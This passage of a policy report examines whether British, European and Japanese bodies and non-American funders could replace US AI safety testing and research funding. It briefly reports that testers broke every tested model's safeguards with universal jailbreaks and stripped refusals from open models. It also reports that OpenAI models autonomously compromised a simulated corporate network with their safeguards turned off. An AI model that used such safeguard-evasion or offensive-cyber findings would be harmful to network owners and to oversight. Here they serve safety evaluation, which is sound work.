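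A formal American export ban would probably block a European demand for access to a model. The developer could not obey both governments, and American law punishes wilful export violations with up to 20 years in prison, a stronger deterrent than a European fine. The company could also withdraw the model from Europe. That would protect European customers to some extent from an untested model, but the Commission's testers would learn nothing more about what the model can do.

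The June directive also covered foreigners inside the United States, so flying the testers to California would not give them access. Export lawyers call the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States a "deemed export", and Lutnick expressly lifted that restriction too in his letter of 30 June. The Commission could appoint American citizens as its independent experts, and they could lawfully use the model. The wording of the ban would determine whether they could send detailed results to Brussels.

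A legal right is more useful against informal pressure. When the White House made its request in September, no law required Anthropic or OpenAI to share their models with Britain, so they lost little by agreeing. A developer with a legal duty to give access could have told the White House that agreeing would mean a fine or the loss of a market. RUSI argues similarly for a common industry standard on access, which would give companies more political weight than each has when negotiating with Washington alone.

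Britain could create such a duty. In August Narayan defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued after the Mythos 5.1 episode that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth". But a British law would make the institute more like a regulator and could lose it some of the companies' goodwill. It also wouldn't stop the US government from replacing a request with an order, as it did in June when Anthropic declined to pause a release.

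### Open-weight models

An institute that downloads an open-weight model can keep testing it whatever the American government or the developer decides later. The institute can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, examine its internal calculations and give foreign colleagues an identical copy. Open-weight models are therefore the most dependable source of work for testers outside the United States.

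Open models are an incomplete replacement because they trail the best closed models. The usual estimate is a gap of months, though RUSI notes that others have challenged the data behind it. RUSI also finds that some open models have come close to the frontier on cyber benchmarks, but that closed models are still better at the hardest reasoning about how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's own comparison is consistent with the benchmark finding, since Kimi K2.7 reproduced everything in the Amazon report. Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, has generally published their weights.

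Even a short gap between closed and open models can be too long for a tester. If open models are six months behind, an institute that lost access to a closed model on its release would have to wait about that long for an open one of similar ability, far longer than either restriction of 2026 lasted. By then millions of people might have used the closed model, and its developer would probably have replaced it. Testing the open model would still show what anyone with enough computing power can now do without safeguards, which governments need to know in any case.

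Testing an open model also cannot show how well another company's safeguards work. In June the argument was about whether people could get round Fable's classifiers, and work on Kimi could not have answered that. Institutes can prepare for closed models by training staff and improving their methods on open ones, but they need access to a closed model to test its safeguards.

### Developers and copies outside the United States

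A strong developer in another country would give testers a model that Washington did not control. Britain's nearest candidate is Google DeepMind, but its American ownership exposes it to American pressure wherever its researchers work. A group of companies including BAE Systems and Babcock has announced plans for what it calls Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". RUSI lists smaller national and regional projects from Latin America to Southeast Asia. In June the minister told the Lords that the British government is putting £1.6 billion into AI firms and hardware. These projects could one day give institutes more models to test, but none had produced a rival to the leading American models by the June ban.

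Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey think it is nearly impossible for Britain to compete with the United States and China. They recommend running frontier models on local computers as protection against a "foreign kill switch". For a testing institute, this would mean holding a copy of the model's weights in Britain. Anthropic could not then switch the model off remotely, so the institute could finish its tests during a dispute.

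Developers have good reasons to refuse to give institutes copies of their models. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the British institute, told the Guardian that even the AI companies lack the security to stop a hostile country from stealing their models, according to Butcher. Each extra copy would give thieves another target. American export rules can also cover re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so an institute might be able to run its copy but not share it with institutes in Paris or Tokyo. The copy would also soon be out of date, and an American government that wanted to cut Britain off could block the export of the next model.

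Woodward and Rogoyski also want governments to negotiate access guarantees with each other, so that access does not depend on commercial arrangements. If Britain had held such a guarantee in September, the White House would have had to break a promise to an ally instead of just asking two companies for a favour. A president could still break the guarantee, but British ministers could have invoked it before Mythos 5.1's release.

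## Public and philanthropic money for AI safety research

American donors provide most of the known money for AI safety research outside the AI companies, so cuts to the US science budget are only part of the risk. Moving a laboratory to London or Montreal gives little protection if its funder stays in California, because an American decision can still stop the payments. Money should still be easier to replace than access to an unreleased model, since many countries have public funds and rich donors.

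### American science funding in 2025 and 2026

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the main federal funder of computer science at American universities. In 2025 it cancelled more than 1,600 grants worth over $1 billion, according to Lakhani's *Judge allows Trump to cut more than $1bn in National Science Foundation* (2025). Grant Witness, a project that tracks cancelled grants, puts the money lost at a lower $693 million in its *NSF Report for Week of Mar 23, 2026* (2026). The figures probably differ because the NSF had restored some grants and had already paid out part of others.

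The courts protected some researchers much better than others. In June 2025, Judge Rita Lin ruled that NSF and two other agencies had wrongly terminated grants to University of California researchers, according to the journal Science (2025). NSF later suspended grants to the university's Los Angeles campus, which the administration accused of antisemitism. NSF argued that a suspension was not a termination, but Lin called this "a distinction without a difference" in a ruling on 12 August, and NSF immediately restored the grants. Higher Ed Dive cites an estimate that $300 million was involved. It also reports that a professor told the court the suspensions had already stalled research and caused one project to lose a graduate student.

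Scientists elsewhere had less success. A coalition of scientific organisations asked a court in Washington to stop the 1,600 cancellations while it heard their case, but the judge refused in September 2025. In March 2026 the court allowed part of the suit to proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *National Science Foundation Fails to Escape Suit From Academics* (2026).

Congress rejected most of the cut that the White House proposed for the National Science Foundation (NSF). The White House requested $3.9 billion for the 2026 fiscal year, a cut of 57 per cent (Griffin, 2026), but Congress enacted $8.75 billion, a cut of 3.4 per cent. According to the American Institute of Physics, the legislation also kept the research account flat and barred NSF from cutting any directorate by more than 5 per cent from its 2024 level. Even the White House request named AI as one of three priorities (Congressional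 Research Service, 2026), though a government can spend heavily on AI research without spending much on safety. On its campaign page, the American Physical Society said it expected another hard fight over the 2027 budget.

An enacted budget doesn't guarantee that researchers receive the money. The administration declined to spend $234 million that Congress had allocated to NSF for equipment and facilities in 2025, according to AIP's *FY2026 National Science Foundation* (2026). In *New Grant Disruptions at NSF*, Ross (2026) wrote in May that NSF was awarding very few new grants and had just terminated a grant for the first time since 2025. In April, NSF had also suspended 18 grants at Berkeley, claiming that researchers had not sufficiently disclosed foreign funding. A foreign donor who wants to protect American researchers should therefore take care with the paperwork, because a dispute over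 a foreign grant can put a federal one at risk.

### What academic AI safety research lost

No reliable total exists for how much AI safety research funding was lost to the NSF cuts. Grant Witness sorts the losses by state and institution, and a grant for making neural networks more dependable may not mention safety.

A breakdown by Granted AI (2026), a company that sells services to grant applicants, suggests that computing was not the main target. The company counted 1,752 cancelled grants worth about $1.4 billion. Science and mathematics education lost 839 grants and the social sciences lost 320, which leaves about 590, worth roughly $420 million, for all other fields. These figures may be unreliable, because the company dates the cancellations to late 2025 and early 2026, while Lakhani's report shows that most had happened by September 2025.

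One US National Science Foundation (NSF) programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, supported research on AI systems that engineers can show, with high confidence, to be safe. NSF announced $10.9 million for it in 2023, though HigherGov's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* lists $20 million in planned funding for the original call. Open Philanthropy, the American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a $5 million grant to NSF to support the programme, so some of the apparently public money came from a private donor. *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) describes two of the awards, which went to members of a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania.

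NSF has since archived the call, but agencies routinely do this after a deadline, so it is weak evidence of a political decision. Grant Engine, a site that copies NSF's data, lists an award from the partnership with Open Philanthropy for a project that tests methods on small self-driving cars, with a listed end date of July 2027. So at least one project seems to have survived, but it is unclear whether NSF cancelled any of the others.

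Losing all $10.9 million in multi-year awards that NSF announced would have made little difference compared with private giving. Coefficient's technical AI safety team gave $157 million in 2025 alone, over 14 times as much. The slowdown in new grants may matter more than the cancellations, because American academics outside dedicated safety organisations are more likely to rely on ordinary computing grants.

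### Coefficient Giving and the other donors

Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In 2024 it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, and in 2025 it committed $351 million, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, about 35 times CAISI's annual appropriation.

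American private funding rose in the year that American public funding fell. Coefficient attributes the increase to rapid AI progress and a growing number of good projects, and does not mention the federal cuts. Private funding may therefore not be a reliable hedge against future cuts, which could just as easily come in a year when donors have less to give.

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, compares the main donors. The table shows the five largest by expected giving in 2026, with the bulletin's estimates in millions of dollars.

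| Funder | Home | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | United States | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Britain | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | United States | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | Switzerland | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | United States, with an Estonian main donor | 35 | 30 |

The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) warns that many of these numbers are guesses and that it counts some money twice. Coefficient provided about 72 per cent of the listed total in 2025 by the bulletin's figure, or about 70 per cent by Coefficient's own lower figure. Its share is expected to fall to about 56 per cent in 2026 because the other donors' funding is growing even faster. Longview mainly advises wealthy people on where to give, so its location in Britain is weak evidence of where the money comes from.

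The variance formula for bodies of unequal size shows roughly how concentrated this funding is. If the donors' giving were uncorrelated, the variance would be 51 to 54 per cent of σ² with the 2025 shares, slightly worse than with two equal donors. With the shares expected for 2026, it would be about 38 per cent, between the results for two and three equal donors.

The donors' fortunes are also correlated. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is largely a stake in OpenAI, and Coefficient Giving expects the AI boom to bring in many new philanthropists (*2025 Letter from the CEO*, 2026). Their money would make the field less dependent on Tuna and Moskovitz but more dependent on the value of AI companies. A crash in that value could reduce grants in London and Berkeley at the same time.

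Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, proposes testing whether a field relies too heavily on one donor by asking whether anyone else could become a grantee's main funder if the current one left. He thinks the answer is often no, and describes strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. He also says that in AI safety Coefficient almost always gives at least ten times as much as any other donor. The bulletin's figures don't support this, since Longview directed about a seventh as much as Coefficient in 2025 and may direct a third as much in 2026. Lewars acknowledges a conflict of interest, since he runs a firm that advises donors and could profit from a wider choice of funds.

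Lewars gives several arguments against his own proposal. New funds would compete for the few experienced grant-makers and would probably make worse decisions at first. Having more independent funders also makes it more likely that one will back a harmful project that all the others have rejected. To limit this danger, he suggests a small number of large funders who share their assessments, but this would also let one mistaken opinion spread among them.

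A more concentrated source of money is also easier for a government to pressure. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a tax bill that would have raised the tax on the largest private foundations' investment income from 1.39 to 10 per cent, but the Senate dropped the increase. In September 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to investigate the funders of organised political violence, and critics feared that officials would use the order against foundations they disliked. Neither measure was about AI safety, but the tax would have reduced grants gradually, and an investigation that froze a foundation's accounts could stop its payments to every country at once.

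### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

AI safety research has already lost one large donor suddenly, without any political cause. The Future Fund was a philanthropic arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange based in the Bahamas. It began making grants in February 2022, and by September it had committed about $160 million to AI safety, pandemic preparedness and other causes. On 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, the fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments.

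When FTX went bankrupt, grantees in several countries lost promised money at the same time, regardless of their own governments' views of their work. Some also had to return money they had already received, because a bankruptcy estate can reclaim past payments for creditors. Effective Ventures, a pair of linked charities in Britain and the United States, agreed to pay the estate about $27 million, roughly what it had received from FTX in 2022. The Alignment Research Center in California returned $1.25 million.

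Open Philanthropy invited grantees affected by the loss of promised FTX money to apply for replacement funding. But in the same month, it paused most new commitments in the part of its portfolio that included AI safety while it worked out how much stricter to be. Its available money had shrunk as share prices fell, and it had many more worthy applicants. It is unclear how much of the FTX money other donors eventually replaced.

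Losing Coefficient would be harder to absorb than losing FTX was. Lewars points out that FTX was a fairly small part of the funding ecosystem when it failed. To replace Coefficient's 2025 grants, the other donors on the bulletin's list would have had to more than triple their giving.

### Money from outside the United States

Britain has made the clearest attempt to build an international source of public money. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund research on making AI systems do what people intend. The fund began with over £15 million and grew to £27 million by February 2026, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries and paid for 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each if the whole fund went to them.

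The British fund's recipients worked in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). They include LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that Bengio founded, and researchers at Yale, MIT and Stanford. Amii (2026) reported that two researchers in Alberta each received $165,000 for a year, with the option of a second, through the fund's Canadian partner. A British grant diversifies funding for American academics who worry about NSF, because US cuts to science spending don't affect it.

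The fund still depends partly on American companies. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic are also partners. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) linked their involvement to Britain's debate about digital sovereignty. Without OpenAI's contribution, the fund would have had £21.4 million, enough for about 48 projects of average size. It could therefore survive the loss of any one company, but the US government could put pressure on all of them.

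The funding was more vulnerable to a change of plan in Britain. In February 2026 the government promised a second round that summer, and the following month the UK AI Security Institute still expected applications to reopen, according to *Our priority research areas*. By August, the institute's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme as unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

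By then some of the team that ran the fund had left. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, and several colleagues founded Resolution, a nonprofit for alignment research, with staff from Timaeus, another research group. The departures may help explain the missing second round, but the institute gave no reason. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the grant is guaranteed and the rest depends on hiring and computing needs. The guaranteed part alone is about three times the size of the entire Alignment Project. Resolution's main site is in Berkeley, so people who had built a British source of funding moved to an organisation with an American office and an American donor.

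Other British funds are smaller or have a narrower purpose. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund that offered researchers worldwide up to £200,000 a project, and a separate scheme that chose 20 projects on risks to society. ARIA, a British government agency for ambitious research, set aside £59 million in 2024 for Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop mathematical guarantees of safety. If each of the 20 projects received its maximum of £200,000, they would bring the total for the Alignment Project and the ARIA programme to about £90 million over several years. At $1.30 to the pound, that is roughly an eighth of what Coefficient expected to commit in 2026 alone.

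Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, funds work on safe and secure AI, including that of ELSA, a network of universities and companies. Much of this work concerns ordinary reliability and privacy, so Horizon grants are a better substitute for NSF's funding than for Coefficient's.

### An organisation in three countries

American donors already fund many organisations abroad. In January 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended £845,790 for ARENA, which trains AI safety engineers in London, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*. Resolution has researchers in London, Melbourne and Berkeley, but started with Coefficient as its only funder. If Coefficient stopped paying, the researchers in all three cities would lose that funding at the same time.

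Some arrangements involve a third government, that of the country where the organisation is legally registered. For example, a research group might work in London, have its legal seat in Switzerland and get all its money from a foundation in California. Britain could refuse its staff visas, Switzerland could withdraw its legal status, and the United States could stop the foundation from paying. If each government has an independent 10 per cent chance of doing so in a given year, the group has a 0.9³, or about 73 per cent, chance of avoiding all three. If its staff, legal seat and funder were all in one country with the same 10 per cent risk, the chance would be 90 per cent.

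Spreading its needs over three countries has made the organisation more fragile, because it needs all of them at once. Operating in several countries protects an organisation only when one country's contribution can replace another's. The group could find a British funder able to cover its whole budget if the American money stopped. It would then have an 81 per cent chance of surviving, which is the probability that neither Britain nor Switzerland acts against it. Moving the legal seat to London as well would raise this to 90 per cent, since only a hostile decision in Britain could then close the group.

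A research group with both British and American funding could pay for its essential work with the British money and use the American money for extra researchers in good years. This would be no safer than having everything in Britain from the start, but the group could lose its American money and still continue its essential work. Few groups could do this today, because a British fund that pays up to £1 million a project cannot support a laboratory that spends tens of millions a year.

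## Whether British and European bodies took up the work

The US centre that tests AI models now works mainly on national security and has published no assessments since June 2026. The fourth premise of the argument for spreading institutions is that bodies in other countries can do the work a damaged body has stopped doing. In Europe, the most likely candidates are the British institute, which already tested many of the same models, and the EU AI Office, which has legal powers the US centre never had.

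### What counts as substitution

A foreign body substitutes for an American one if it does the same task at similar quality and took up that task because the American body stopped, or at least after it stopped. Growth that was already planned does not count. Suppose an American and a British institute each publish ten assessments a year, and British ministers have already paid for five more next year. If the American institute then stops publishing, British output still rises by half, but next year's total is 15 assessments instead of 25, and none of the American work has been replaced.

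The American mandate moved away from research on human control in June 2025, but the public assessments stopped a year later. A British project that began in early 2026 could therefore be a substitute for the research on human control, but not for the assessments, which were still running at the time.

If two institutes were already examining the same models before a political shock, losing one still leaves the other's results. This redundancy protects only the work the second institute was already doing. It does not show that the second institute can expand to fill a gap.

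### The British institute's budget and staff

UK AISI received £240 million in the British government's June 2025 spending review, according to Out-Law News. Mint's opinion column *AI oversight* puts the institute's annual budget at about £66 million and calls it the world's best-funded agency of its kind. At the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, £66 million is about $89 million.

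This is 5.9 times the American centre's funding if the federal loan is included, which matches Transformer's ratio. Without the loan it is nearly nine times, slightly more than AP's ratio of eight. AP may have started from a slightly lower British figure, since £240 million over four years is £60 million a year, or about $80 million.

In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million. Ministers cited growing cyber risks, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which mentioned security incidents during tests by OpenAI and Anthropic as background. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) said the wider package would also reduce British dependence on other countries. American behaviour may have influenced the promise, which came less than two weeks after Washington dropped its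 request that developers withhold new models from British testers. But the cyber threat would have been a reason to spend more even if the American centre had gone on publishing. The £120 million is the best candidate for substitution in Britain so far, but it will count only if the institute spends it on work the Americans have given up.

The institute had grown to over 100 technical staff, not counting its policy and operations teams, according to its parent department's annual report for the year to March 2026 (DSIT, 2026). Transformer put the institute's staff at more than three times the American centre's.

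Its leadership has also changed a lot. Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director in September 2025, and Henry de Zoete was in charge a year later. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, became vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, was a more serious loss. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving (2026) wrote that he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and would remain an adviser. He called the institute his favourite job so far and thought its bureaucratic friction had fallen. His departure therefore has little in common with the White House's removal of Collin Burns from the American centre.

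It still matters for the fourth premise, because he took expertise from Britain to the United States. Resolution, the nonprofit he co-founded, launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent, as Clark (2026) reported at the time in *Import AI 461*. The founders' announcement, *sequent scale and automation*, gives a target of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

The founders wanted theorists and engineers to work closely together, many of them in one building. They also expected developers to hold back their best models from outsiders with weak security, and warned that a developer might be unable to share a model at all if someone else controlled access. An office in Berkeley doesn't solve that problem, but in September 2026 American organisations received Mythos 5.1 while British testers did not. Researchers who need the newest models therefore have a practical reason to be in the United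 States, even when its government has lost interest in their subject.

### What the institute published

In 2024 the institute mostly published tools and early lessons. That November it released dozens of tests for language models and offered rewards to outsiders who designed new ones, according to AISI's website. The tests run on Inspect, the institute's free evaluation software. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent testers in the United States now use Inspect. Shared software makes it easier for one body to take over another's work, because the new team can run the existing test code instead of rebuilding it.

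The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 brought together two years of results. According to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, models' success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025. Models could also complete hour-long software engineering tasks more than 40 per cent of the time, up from under 5 per cent two years earlier. The institute's testers broke the safeguards of every system they tried, but the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes with one generation of models to several hours with a later one.

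In 2026 the institute published more about individual models. In April it reported on Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. It later found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In August it issued a technical report on an incident in its own cyber tests, which AISI said had involved seven models and 122 runs. The incident reflects poorly on the institute's control of its experiments, but publishing the details lets other testers avoid the same mistake.

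A foreign ministry that used to read American assessments can get much of the same kind of information from these reports. The reports aren't substitutes under the strict definition, because the institute was already publishing such results before the American centre stopped.

### The Zero Energy test

The institute's most demanding published experiment, reported on 1 December 2026, used a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model can attack without harming anyone. The range, called Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute built it over five months with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

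Unlike the institute's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no planted route for an attacker to follow to the goal, and the models were given no hints. To succeed, a model had to supply the hash of an administrator's password, a scrambled form that an attacker can reuse to gain access. The network had automated defences but no security staff watching it, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. The testers turned off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks and disconnected the range from the internet.

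Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 12 runs for each of the two models. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs, and an infrastructure fault cut the other one short. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Its median run took about 15 hours and cost $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A dozen runs at the median cost would come to about $2,000, far less than the cost of five months of specialists' work. Another institute could easily pay to repeat the test but would struggle to find people who could build the next one.

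The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, so only time and cost can now distinguish them. Twelve successes out of twelve still leave some doubt about reliability. If the runs were independent, a true success rate as low as 74 per cent would be compatible with the result at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

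A setup error further limits the result. It gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the researchers had intended, though no login details. The experiment therefore shows what the models can do once they are partly inside a network. It does not show that they can break in from outside or evade a security team that is looking for them. According to The Jakarta Post, the institute called its results "a floor, not a ceiling" because it had seen the models carry out original security research and suspected that they could do more. They may be capable of more, but the error made this task easier than intended.

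The next version of the test will isolate the network better and try one starting point outside it and one inside. The institute also plans to test models from other companies. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that the institute expects open-weight models with similar abilities may appear in 2027. The NCSC used the result to tell organisations to patch flaws within hours and to review any cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier, a public warning that a secret test could not have supported as well.

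Zero Energy is high-quality work and close to what the American centre does, but it does not count as substitution, because the British had planned work of this kind long before the American centre stopped publishing. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, February 2025) described how the institute was moving from short hacking puzzles to realistic networks with defensive tools. After the Mythos Preview test, while the American centre was still publishing, the institute said it would simulate hardened and defended networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

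The same problem of timing applies to other British work that might seem to fill an American gap. Research on human control was already on the British institute's agenda when the American mandate changed. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Britain launched its international fund for alignment research a week after the White House called for similar funding, so it is hard to treat the fund as a reply to American neglect. British testers did not take up the American centre's work on social harms such as bias, because their own government had removed bias from the institute's remit.

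### Goodwill and independence

Cavanaugh and Camilleri consider the British institute highly effective but think its way of working is under threat, because it depends on developers' goodwill, which they no longer take for granted after the autumn's dispute over access. They want the institute to rely less on early access, for instance by helping British testing firms grow and studying how to verify that AI developers keep their promises. This would make the institute more robust but take it further from testing unreleased models, the work that most needs a backup, because private firms would have even less power than the institute to insist on seeing those models.

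The government has shown little interest in giving the institute legal powers. In October 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked whether it would get binding regulatory functions, and Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government by stressing its commitment to scientific research. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without British tests, the institute responded that it remained in daily contact with the company.

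Close contact with the companies may also make the institute less critical of them. Leung used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and Irving worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Testers with this background know where to look for faults, but they may share the companies' assumptions or hope to work for them again. The institute also has a reason to be polite because it can lose access at any time. So far its publications show little sign of such deference. It has reported that people can get round the safeguards of every system it tested, and it published the Zero Energy results while OpenAI was under pressure over security incidents. Irving used to believe that most useful safety research belonged inside the companies, but while working at the institute he came to think that they pursue too narrow a set of ideas and need independent groups to try others.

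Parliament has had more trouble reaching the institute than the developers have. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee complained in a letter to de Zoete that its July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that the institute had then offered a date during a recess.

### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office is a regulator. It deals with some of the same models as the institutes, but it checks whether a company has met its legal duties, and its evidence may have to stand up in court.

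| | Testing institute | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | What can the model do, and how well do its safeguards work? | Has the developer obeyed the law? |
| Access to models | Usually voluntary | Compulsory if necessary |
| Main evidence | The institute's own experiments | The developer's documents, with tests where needed |
| After a bad result | Advice to the developer, a warning to ministers, sometimes a public report | An order to fix or withdraw the model, or a fine |

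Unlike an institute, a regulator can act on the dangers it finds, but it may have to keep its findings confidential while it prepares a case. An institute can publish a surprising result after a dozen runs, but a regulator that fined a company on the same evidence would have to defend every detail, including a setup error like the one in Zero Energy.

The office's main achievement so far is the code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which appeared in July 2025, about two months after the legal deadline. Independent experts, including Bengio, led the drafting. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most powerful models and commits their developers to assess four dangers: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and large-scale manipulation. Developers decide in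 advance how much risk they will accept, and they report to the office on each model.

Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to prove in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The code comes closer to replacing the reporting duties in President Biden's revoked order than to replacing the American centre's experiments. EU legislators adopted the AI Act, which required the code, in 2024, when Biden's order was still in force, so the requirement was not a response to the revocation. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, seven months after the order ended. Developers' full reports go to the office and not to the public, so they do little to replace the American assessments for outsiders.

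The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but only one of its units specialised in AI safety, so total headcount is a poor measure of its ability to test models. Other units worked on subjects such as robotics, innovation and health. With so few safety specialists, the office has to rely heavily on what developers tell it and on outside experts.

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect in August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Four months is too little time to tell whether the office will use these powers against a large American company.

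In 2026 the EU also passed a law that delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which are used in sensitive areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. For most of these systems, the law moved the start date from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the new date is August 2028. The Commission had argued that companies could not comply before the technical standards were ready. Critics of the EU's rules had also wanted a delay, so the law is some evidence that Europe shared in the wider retreat from regulation. But the law did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, and the office kept the powers that matter most for frontier testing.

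### France and Germany

Germany's federal cybersecurity office, the BSI, publishes guidance on securing AI systems, which overlaps with only a small part of the American centre's work.

France announced its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, INESIA, on 31 January 2025, 11 days after Trump revoked Biden's order. Two of its members, Inria and LNE, had been part of the French evaluation programme since 2024, so the announcement may not have been a response to the revocation. The French cybersecurity agency and a government team that studies digital platforms also take part. INESIA coordinates these organisations' existing staff and has no separate legal status, so creating it added far fewer testers than founding a new institute would have. It has worked with other institutes on how to evaluate models, which makes it easier for France to take over a test in future, provided that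 the four organisations can spare people from other duties.

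## Whether Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and others took up the work

British and European bodies replaced little of what the American centre stopped doing, so the remaining candidates to replace it are the smaller institutes of the International Network. *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), an April draft from Japan's Cabinet Office on strengthening the Japanese institute, divides the world's institutes into three groups. The British and American governments build their own capacity to test models, the EU relies on law, and Singapore, Canada and South Korea use open-source tools and outside researchers to produce guidance that companies can apply. The third group could replace American guidance fairly easily but would struggle to replace American tests of unreleased models.

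### Japan's plan for an institute of British size

Japan founded its AI Safety Institute, J-AISI, in February 2024 inside IPA, a technology agency. Twelve ministries and agencies and five research organisations take part, according to J-AISI (2026). Its executive director, Akiko Murakami, is also chief data officer of an insurance group. In March 2026 the institute had about 30 full-time and part-time staff, compared with about 60 at the American centre and 200 at the British institute, according to J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026).

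J-AISI mostly publishes guides for companies on what to evaluate, how to manage data quality, what a chief AI officer should do, and how to red-team a system (attack it on purpose to find its weaknesses). In September 2025 it also released a free evaluation tool, and about ten companies joined a task force to improve it.

The Cabinet Office wrote that J-AISI lacked the resources to build its own evaluation tools or assess models itself. The institute had paid NEC and other companies to develop a tool, and had distributed datasets from Japan's National Institute of Informatics under its own name. It did not test for backdoors, which are hidden weaknesses that someone could exploit later. The Cabinet Office said J-AISI had produced only guides because it was short of staff and money.

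J-AISI gives two further reasons for its narrow role. Civil service pay rules make it hard to hire AI specialists. It also calls itself a "virtual organization" and says it cannot react quickly because its members follow different rules for handling information and answer to several layers of management. A bigger budget would not change this structure, and the differing information rules matter for testing unreleased models because developers want to know exactly who will see their secrets. The Cabinet Office plans to use Japan's security clearance system to protect such information.

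On 19 December 2025 the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told her ministers to aim for 200 staff at J-AISI, as in Britain. The Cabinet Office plans to reach 60 by the end of the 2026 fiscal year and 100 within about three years. The supplementary budget for 2025 included ¥8.8 billion for J-AISI, compared with ¥380 million the year before. The ¥8.8 billion is about $59 million at the exchange rate the Cabinet Office uses for the American budget, or nearly six times the American centre's annual appropriation, but it is a one-off sum, and part of it pays for research on robots that work alongside people.

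The staffing plan is less impressive than the budget. The Cabinet Office asked ministries to lend J-AISI 13 officials for one or two years, but only three were to work on security. Five would write industry guidelines and study certification, three would run the organisation, and two would handle foreign relations and a survey of AI use. J-AISI was also hiring researchers, who will have to do most of the testing. Under the roadmap, they would build a test environment in the first year, then assess whether models help with chemical and biological weapons, among other risks.

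Japan's expansion could eventually back up the American centre, but so far it is not a substitute. Takaichi gave her order six months after the American mandate changed and six months before the American reports stopped. She cited public anxiety about AI, while the Cabinet Office also wanted to make Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI. Neither gave the American retreat as a reason. J-AISI kept "safety" in its name, though it plans to give more weight to security, as in Britain and the United States.

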